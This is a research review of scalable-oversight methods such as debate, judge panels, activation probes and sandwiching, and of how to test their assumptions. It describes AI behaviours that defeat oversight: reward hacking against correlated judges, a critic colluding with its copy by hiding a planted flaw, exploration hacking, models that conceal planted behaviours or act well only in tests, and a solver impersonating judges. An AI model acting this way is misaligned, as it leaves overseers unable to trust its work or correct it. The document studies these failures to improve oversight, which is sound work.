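A developer could try to get a more independent check by reading a model's activations instead of its answers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on true-or-false claims from five datasets, using 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Text overseers used each model's probability of answering "yes" when asked if a claim was true. Activation overseers were probes fitted to labelled examples.

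After the researchers adjusted the text overseers to call claims true as often as the probes did, pairs of text overseers jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims, and pairs of probes accepted 9.1%. Without this adjustment, the text figure was 30.2%. But the probes' errors were no less correlated, at 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the text overseers.

Nearly all of the improvement came from greater accuracy. The formula's first term, the overlap expected by chance, fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes learned from labelled examples, while the text overseers answered without training or a chance to reason, so the experiment doesn't show that probes would beat a well-trained text judge.

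Pairing models from different families helped little. With one kind of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced joint acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9% even though the correlation fell.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that 61 is larger than 72, they must share an error. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers look as consistent as correct ones. Depending on the dataset, checking for contradictions found 30% to 78% of the errors shared by the text overseers and 5% to 77% of those shared by the probes.

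### Errors that optimisation can reach

None of these experiments used outputs optimised to fool the judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what happens when a model searches for answers that a panel will score highly. They treat each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Averaging the scores leaves the part of the error that the judges share, as it does with human reviewers.

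The developer can't detect the error that judges share from their scores alone. If every judge overrates an answer by one point, the scores are the same as accurate scores for an answer that is one point better. The developer needs an outside measure of quality to tell the two cases apart.

Now suppose a model generates *K* candidate answers and submits the one with the highest average score. Some of that score is likely to be error. If the errors have no extreme tails and average zero across candidates, the expected overstatement is at most √(2*v* ln *K*), where *v* is the variance of the panel's average error. With 1,000 candidates, and judges whose errors each have a standard deviation of one point, the limits are:

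- 1.2 points for nine independent judges
- 2.6 points for nine judges with a correlation of 0.44
- 2.5 points for 100 judges with a correlation of 0.44

Adding 91 judges is therefore almost useless against a search that can exploit their shared errors.

Both *v* and the correlation depend on which answers the developer measures. The limit still holds if the search adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet the same assumptions given everything tried so far. Afrin and Shihab warn that this condition can fail when a model keeps changing in training.

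For example, suppose two judges independently accept 10% of ordinary wrong answers, but both always accept wrong answers that use a rhetorical trick. If one wrong answer in 1,000 uses the trick, the measured correlation between their errors is only about 0.01. A model trained against these judges could learn to use the trick every time, and both would then accept all of its wrong answers. The developer therefore has to measure shared errors on outputs that an optimised model could produce, not on a sample from before training.

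Afrin and Shihab's experiments are small. In one, averaging five judges instead of using a single judge raised the accuracy of the selected maths answers by about 3 percentage points. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so this result is weak evidence about stronger models.

### Two copies with opposed rewards

Opposed rewards give a critic a reason to report any flaw it notices, but they don't help it notice flaws that its own misconceptions hide. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in random seed. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

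Repeated attempts by a single model have a similar limit. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this on rough numerical estimates. Each model had an average error on each question, and its attempts varied independently around that average, so averaging many attempts removes the variation but leaves the average error. Asking a copy of the model to look for mistakes may still help, because criticising an answer is a different task from writing one.

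Copies that share an outside aim can also coordinate despite opposed rewards. Suppose the winner of a debate gains 1 and the loser loses 1. The solver has hidden a flaw in a program, and both copies would gain *G* if the flaw went undetected. The critic gets 1 if it exposes the flaw and −1 + *G* if it stays silent, so if it considers only its own payoff, it stays silent only when *G* exceeds 2.

But a critic that values its copy's payoff as much as its own will add the two together. The debate payoffs then sum to zero whatever it does, so any positive *G* is enough to keep it silent. Zero-sum rewards therefore wouldn't stop models that reasoned this way, though this doesn't show that current models do. Training could still end the silence by reinforcing occasional objections, unless the critic avoided making any.

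Copies are a more obvious danger in peer prediction, where nobody earns a reward for objecting and deceptive participants can form a majority.

### What different developers, data and information add

Using models from different developers does little to make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation was only about 0.05 higher between models from the same family than between models from different families. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 among Gemini models. Using different developers may help more against coordination, because their models are less likely to share a hidden aim or predict what the other will do. This argument is reasonable, but these experiments did not test it because they measured only errors.

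Different training data should help if it gives the models different knowledge. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, and the strong models improved more when the two had made different mistakes. This relationship was much weaker, but still present, after accounting for the difference in accuracy. But leading developers probably train on much of the same public text, which Spiro suggests as one reason for similar errors. None of these studies isolates the effect of training data.

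Giving participants different information looks more promising. A critic that can run the program or inspect an experiment's raw results has evidence that doesn't depend on how either model interprets a written summary. To measure errors that judges share, Afrin and Shihab likewise prefer an exact verifier and a separate judge to two closely related language models. But an extra source helps only if it doesn't repeat the same faulty measurement, and many of the questions that most need oversight have no exact verifier.

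Taking information away from the critic could make matters worse. The critic might avoid some of the solver's mistakes, but it would also find the solver's lies harder to recognise. In debate, the developer should let the critic see what the solver saw and give it additional evidence.

### Deterring and detecting coordination

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews how people prevent collusion in markets and public contracts. Collusion is easiest when a few participants interact repeatedly, can observe one another and have much to gain, and when outside monitoring is weak. Two models that check each other's work thousands of times could easily meet most of these conditions.

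The survey groups the remedies into penalties, rewards for reporting, monitoring, better market rules and independent governance. Some depend on features of human cartels that AI systems may lack. For example, offering immunity to the first company that confesses works because each company wants to protect itself, but copies of an AI system with a common aim may have no reason to confess first.

Penalties require some sign that collusion has occurred. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation in which penalising pricing programs for charging more than the market average almost eliminated collusion. A high price is easy to see, but a critic that says nothing may be hiding a flaw or may have found none. It is also hard to decide which model or training episode was responsible. And a penalty or bad reputation may not last, because a developer can easily copy or slightly modify a model.

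Rules that limit information can make collusion unstable. In a sealed-bid auction, members of a cartel can't immediately see whether one of them has broken the agreement. But in debate the critic has to see the solver's work, so a developer can't simply keep the two apart. Penalising all agreement wouldn't work either, since honest models that reach the right answer will also agree.

Published monitors that read models' activations have achieved nearly perfect scores at detecting collusion, but Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that these monitors mostly detect whether an agent has been instructed to collude. In the original tests, every colluder had received such an instruction and no honest agent had. When Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused, one published monitor did no better than chance, and their version of another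 flagged 85% of the refusers and 88% of the colluders.

They also trained a monitor on agents that had received identical instructions and chosen freely whether to collude. With the instruction removed from the context, its AUROC was 0.73 (guessing gives 0.5), so the activations carry some information about the decision itself. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest groups, this monitor detected 45% of collusion attempts. If one group in 1,000 were colluding, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

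The monitors did much better, with an AUROC of 0.995, on agents that had acquired a collusive goal through fine-tuning and weren't instructed to collude. However, the researchers acknowledge that the monitors may have detected other traces of the fine-tuning. The experiments didn't include models that had learned to coordinate during ordinary training without anyone intending it, the case that matters most for incentive-based oversight.

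## Tests that could show whether an assumption holds

Researchers can test a collusion monitor only on collusion they already know about, and most of the other assumptions are hard to test for similar reasons. Buhl and colleagues give the fullest account so far of what a developer would have to show. Their debate safety case, a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe for a particular use, lists the evidence each step needs.

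The system is an AI agent that does research for an AI company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. The main risk they examine is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The argument makes four claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Main gap |
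|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible | Further training brings little improvement, and the debaters aren't avoiding high-scoring strategies | No reliable way to rule out exploration hacking |
| 2. An agent that plays this well rarely makes mistakes | A proof that a short debate gives about the same answers as an exhaustive one, and trial debates on questions with known answers | Judges may make systematic errors, and evidence for stability is missing |
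| 3. The error rate stays low in use | Continued debate training on the agent's real work | Retraining has to be frequent enough |
| 4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Misleading statements that aren't false may go unnoticed |

The first two claims depend on three key assumptions. The debaters must have explored the strategies that would earn high rewards. The protocol must prevent obfuscated arguments from winning. And human judges must usually be right about the small claims they settle. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

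The fourth claim requires a number for the error rate. In a run of 1,000 actions, an error rate of 1% means about ten bad actions, and the safety case assumes that each does as much harm as possible. The claim then holds only if sabotage takes considerably more than ten bad actions. Evidence that debate makes judges somewhat more accurate doesn't establish the error rate.

### Questions that only the testers can answer

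Researchers can test a judge on questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. Bowman and colleagues developed a version of this called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. The model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use an oversight method to try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help. The experts then grade the result, and if it isn't good enough, the researchers revise the method and try again. The goal is a method that works the first time, so that nobody needs the experts.

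The design is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes measuring a method by the gap between a model's performance under non-expert supervision and its performance under expert supervision.

In the first experiment, Bowman and colleagues used an answer key instead of experts, and participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

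*Confirmation bias* reanalysed the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation for part of this. On exam questions, participants were most accurate when they didn't talk to the assistant, and they sent more messages on questions they got wrong (5.6 on average, against 4.5 on those they got right). This would make sense if people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted what the assistant told them. The pattern isn't conclusive, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. It also didn't appear in the other task, on long stories.

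Simple deference can produce such gains. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions, and the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. Guessing on the rest gives the person 70% overall, the same as the model. Deferring on the rest gives 40% + 0.7 × 60%, or 82%. Together they score 12 points higher than either does alone, although the person hasn't caught any of the model's mistakes on the questions they didn't know. If the model deliberately gave the wrong answer to every one of those questions, the person's accuracy would fall to 40%.

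### A study in which checking didn't help

*Confirmation bias* also reports a larger experiment with 106 freelancers. Each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first stated how likely each answer was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, and gave a final probability. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

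Over roughly 1,700 total hours of research, participants with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone got 75%, so on average the participants would have done at least as well by accepting every answer it gave.

The researchers designed the study to detect a benefit of about 8 percentage points. But scores varied little between participants, and the published figures make a benefit of more than about 1 point unlikely for these questions.

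Participants who researched GPT-4's answers became more confident in them even when they were wrong, although their confidence rose more when the answers were right. Many treated finding no contradiction as confirmation. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the truth.

The model is old and neither group saw a debate, so the study provides little evidence about more elaborate methods. But the baseline it recommends, accepting the answer the model chose to defend, is useful for any of them. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, human judges were right 57.6% of the time after debate. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models that served as an AI judge, was right 92.9% of the time on questions from the same set before reading any debate, so people would have been right much more often if they had accepted that model's answers.

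A method that does worse than deferring to the model might be worthwhile if it still worked when the model lied, but testing this requires a model that lies.

### Measuring how much honesty pays

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring what a model would gain or lose by lying. For each question, one run has an agent argue for the true answer and another has it argue for a false one. If the judge ends up giving the agent's answer a probability of *p*ₜ in the first run and *p*ᶠ in the second, the agent score difference is:

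ASD = ln *p*ₜ − ln *p*ᶠ

If the judge believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs.

Judge accuracy can be high even when the agent has no incentive to tell the truth. Suppose a judge believes whatever the agent says. A lie would earn the agent as much as the truth, so the agent score difference would be zero. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was free to choose its answer, it argued for the right one more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate.

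In a small test on 100 school-level maths problems, Sudhir and colleagues used a version of the measure that works out as twice the difference between the two probabilities, so its maximum is 2. The scores were:

- 1.37 to 1.42 for debate
- 1.24 for the judge's own opinion, with no help
- 1.23 when the judge read a single argument
- 0.28 to 0.37 for consultancy, where the judge could ask the agent questions

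Debate therefore widened the probability gap between true and false answers by only 7 to 9 percentage points compared with no help. Consultancy did much worse than no help, because agents often persuaded the judge to accept false answers.

The agent score difference also indicates how strong an outside aim must be to outweigh the payoff (worth more than 0.29 points in the first example). It can't show whether a model has an outside aim or cares about the payoff at all.

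Another limit is that the agents lied because the researchers told them to, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might be better at it. The average can also hide a serious failure. If 99 questions score 1.4 and one scores −2, the average is still about 1.37, but a model that could choose when to lie would lie on that one. Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst scores as well.

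### Models with planted faults

Researchers can also plant a fault in a model and see whether an oversight method finds or removes it. *AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a geopolitical loyalty, that the model doesn't admit to when asked. An AI investigator then used various tools to try to discover each model's behaviour.

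Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. Models taught the behaviour through synthetic documents were easier to audit than models taught through demonstrations, and better training against confessing made the audit harder still. A high detection rate may therefore apply only to faults planted in the same way. Failures are more informative, since a method that misses planted faults probably can't be relied on to catch those that arise unintentionally.

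Kenton and colleagues tried a milder version in their debate training, instructing the solver to give wrong answers and, in some runs, the critic to mislead the judge. The solver learned to ignore the instruction, and its peak accuracy was about the same as in normal runs. With a weakened judge, though, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept believing the critic.

This is good evidence that the payoff can override an instruction, but weaker evidence about a model with aims of its own, which might try to protect them from training. Buhl and colleagues therefore want researchers to build models that deliberately hack exploration and test possible remedies on them.

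### Training an opponent against a fixed model

They also suggest stopping the training of Alice, the debater under test, while continuing to train Bob against her. If Bob learns to win much more often, the two were not at an equilibrium, perhaps because one of them had been avoiding good arguments. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that they were at an equilibrium.

Computer Go provides a precedent. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, learned mainly by playing against itself. In an idealised form, such training converges to play that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength,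 but it lost to human amateurs.

Their first opponent had won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. The researchers blocked that trick, repeated the training, and found a second weakness involving stones arranged in a loop. Wang and colleagues point out that an opponent trained this way gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a player is. A failed attack may mean that the player is sound or that the attacker didn't train for long enough.

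Kenton and colleagues ran a less demanding check by pairing solvers and critics from different points in the same training run. Both seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through, with no sign of cycling between strategies. This suggests that training had settled. But all the opponents came from one run, so the check may have missed weaknesses, as KataGo's self-play did.

In debate, unlike in Go, Bob may start winning more either because he has found real errors or because he has learned to fool the judge, as the critic did in Kenton and colleagues' early runs without a word limit. Researchers can tell which only by using questions whose answers are already known.

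For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If their assumptions hold, an honest Alice gets at least a known payoff on average and a lying Alice gets almost nothing, so the developer can tell from her payoff whether training succeeded. But a lying Alice can also get a high payoff if Bob is poorly trained, so the developer would have to train Bob against her first.

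The amount is also small. In the earlier example with three levels and a ρ of 4, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/256. If her payoff varies between debates with a standard deviation of 0.4, it takes about 42,000 debates to reduce the standard error of her average payoff to half that amount.

### Changing one condition at a time

Most of these tests show whether a whole scheme works. To find out which assumption matters, researchers have to vary one condition and hold the others fixed.

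The research group Arcadia Alignment varied search effort, the counterpart of liquidity, in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). It generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and up to 20 rebuttals of each critique. It could then calculate what would happen if either side searched more widely and used the candidates the judge rated highest.

When the solver searched more widely on programming problems, it convinced the judge more often, but accuracy fell. Adding a critic prevented this, while letting the critic search more widely made no clear difference. Debate's benefit on programming problems and visual puzzles didn't come only from more computation, because a solver given as many extra tokens as a full debate still did worse than debate. On formal proofs, that solver did no worse than debate.

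The main results cover only 28 problems, and generating the text cost about \$500 per problem. The method also involves no training, so it can't reveal a trick that a model would learn on one problem and use on others.

It is hard to change only one condition in a test. Carro and colleagues compared panels of seven AI judges who discussed a debate before deciding. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges were different models, and lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% when all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. This suggests that independence helps, but the mixed panels also had varied personas and were more accurate before discussion, so the panels differed in at least three ways.

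*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes checking two conditions before using debate: whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising right answers, and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. In the experiment, the conditions either both held or both failed. A follow-up could test them separately by pairing a strong critic with a judge that only summarises, and a weak critic with a judge that verifies.

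### What a clean record proves

Suppose an oversight method handles 300 randomly chosen cases without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit at 95% confidence after *n* cases without a failure is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 such cases, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. A single failure among the 300 cases would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

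This conclusion holds only if the test cases come from the same source as the real ones and are independent of each other. If the tests left out a kind of case that makes up 5% of the real work, the method could fail on all of it, and the overall failure rate could be about 6%. The developer may learn little more from ten rewordings of each of 30 questions than from the 30 questions alone, and 30 cases without a failure only put the rate below about 10%.

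The developer also can't try many methods and report only the best. If 20 methods each have a true failure rate of 1%, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them gets through 300 cases without a failure. Sandwiching experiments are prone to this problem because researchers keep revising a method until it passes, so the final version needs to be tested on new questions.

Most importantly, the model must behave the same way in tests as in use. If it can recognise tests and behaves well only during them, passing any number of them doesn't show how it will behave elsewhere. Buhl and colleagues try to avoid this problem by continuing to train the agent on debates about its real work. This removes the difference between testing and use, but detects only failures the judge can recognise.

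### Questions nobody can answer

Nearly all of these tests need an answer key at some point, but incentive-based oversight is meant for questions that don't have one. A method that works on questions with an answer key can fail on the others without any visible change. For example, a judge might be right 95% of the time on questions people can check and 60% of the time on the rest. Every debate would still end in a verdict, and the developer would have only the 95% figure.

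When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, reward rose while accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solver's answers contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. Anyone who read those answers would have noticed the impersonation, but a subtler trick could have produced the same rise in reward.

Buhl and colleagues recognise that human judgement may be accurate in mathematics but unreliable in areas where nobody can verify it. Test questions are also likely to be easier in other ways, as Canavan and colleagues found for consistency methods. A sandwiching test can't rely on experts to grade the tasks that concern Bowkis and colleagues, because experts may disagree even about the individual steps.

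Developers can still get partial evidence. They can plant an error in a research paper and see whether the critic finds it, although planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. They can use forecasting questions that nobody can answer today but events will settle later. They can also test whether a method keeps working as questions get harder, as *Confirmation bias* recommends. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 85% to 70% is a clear warning. If accuracy stays at 95% up to the hardest questions anyone can check, that is encouraging, but the judge could still fail on slightly harder ones.
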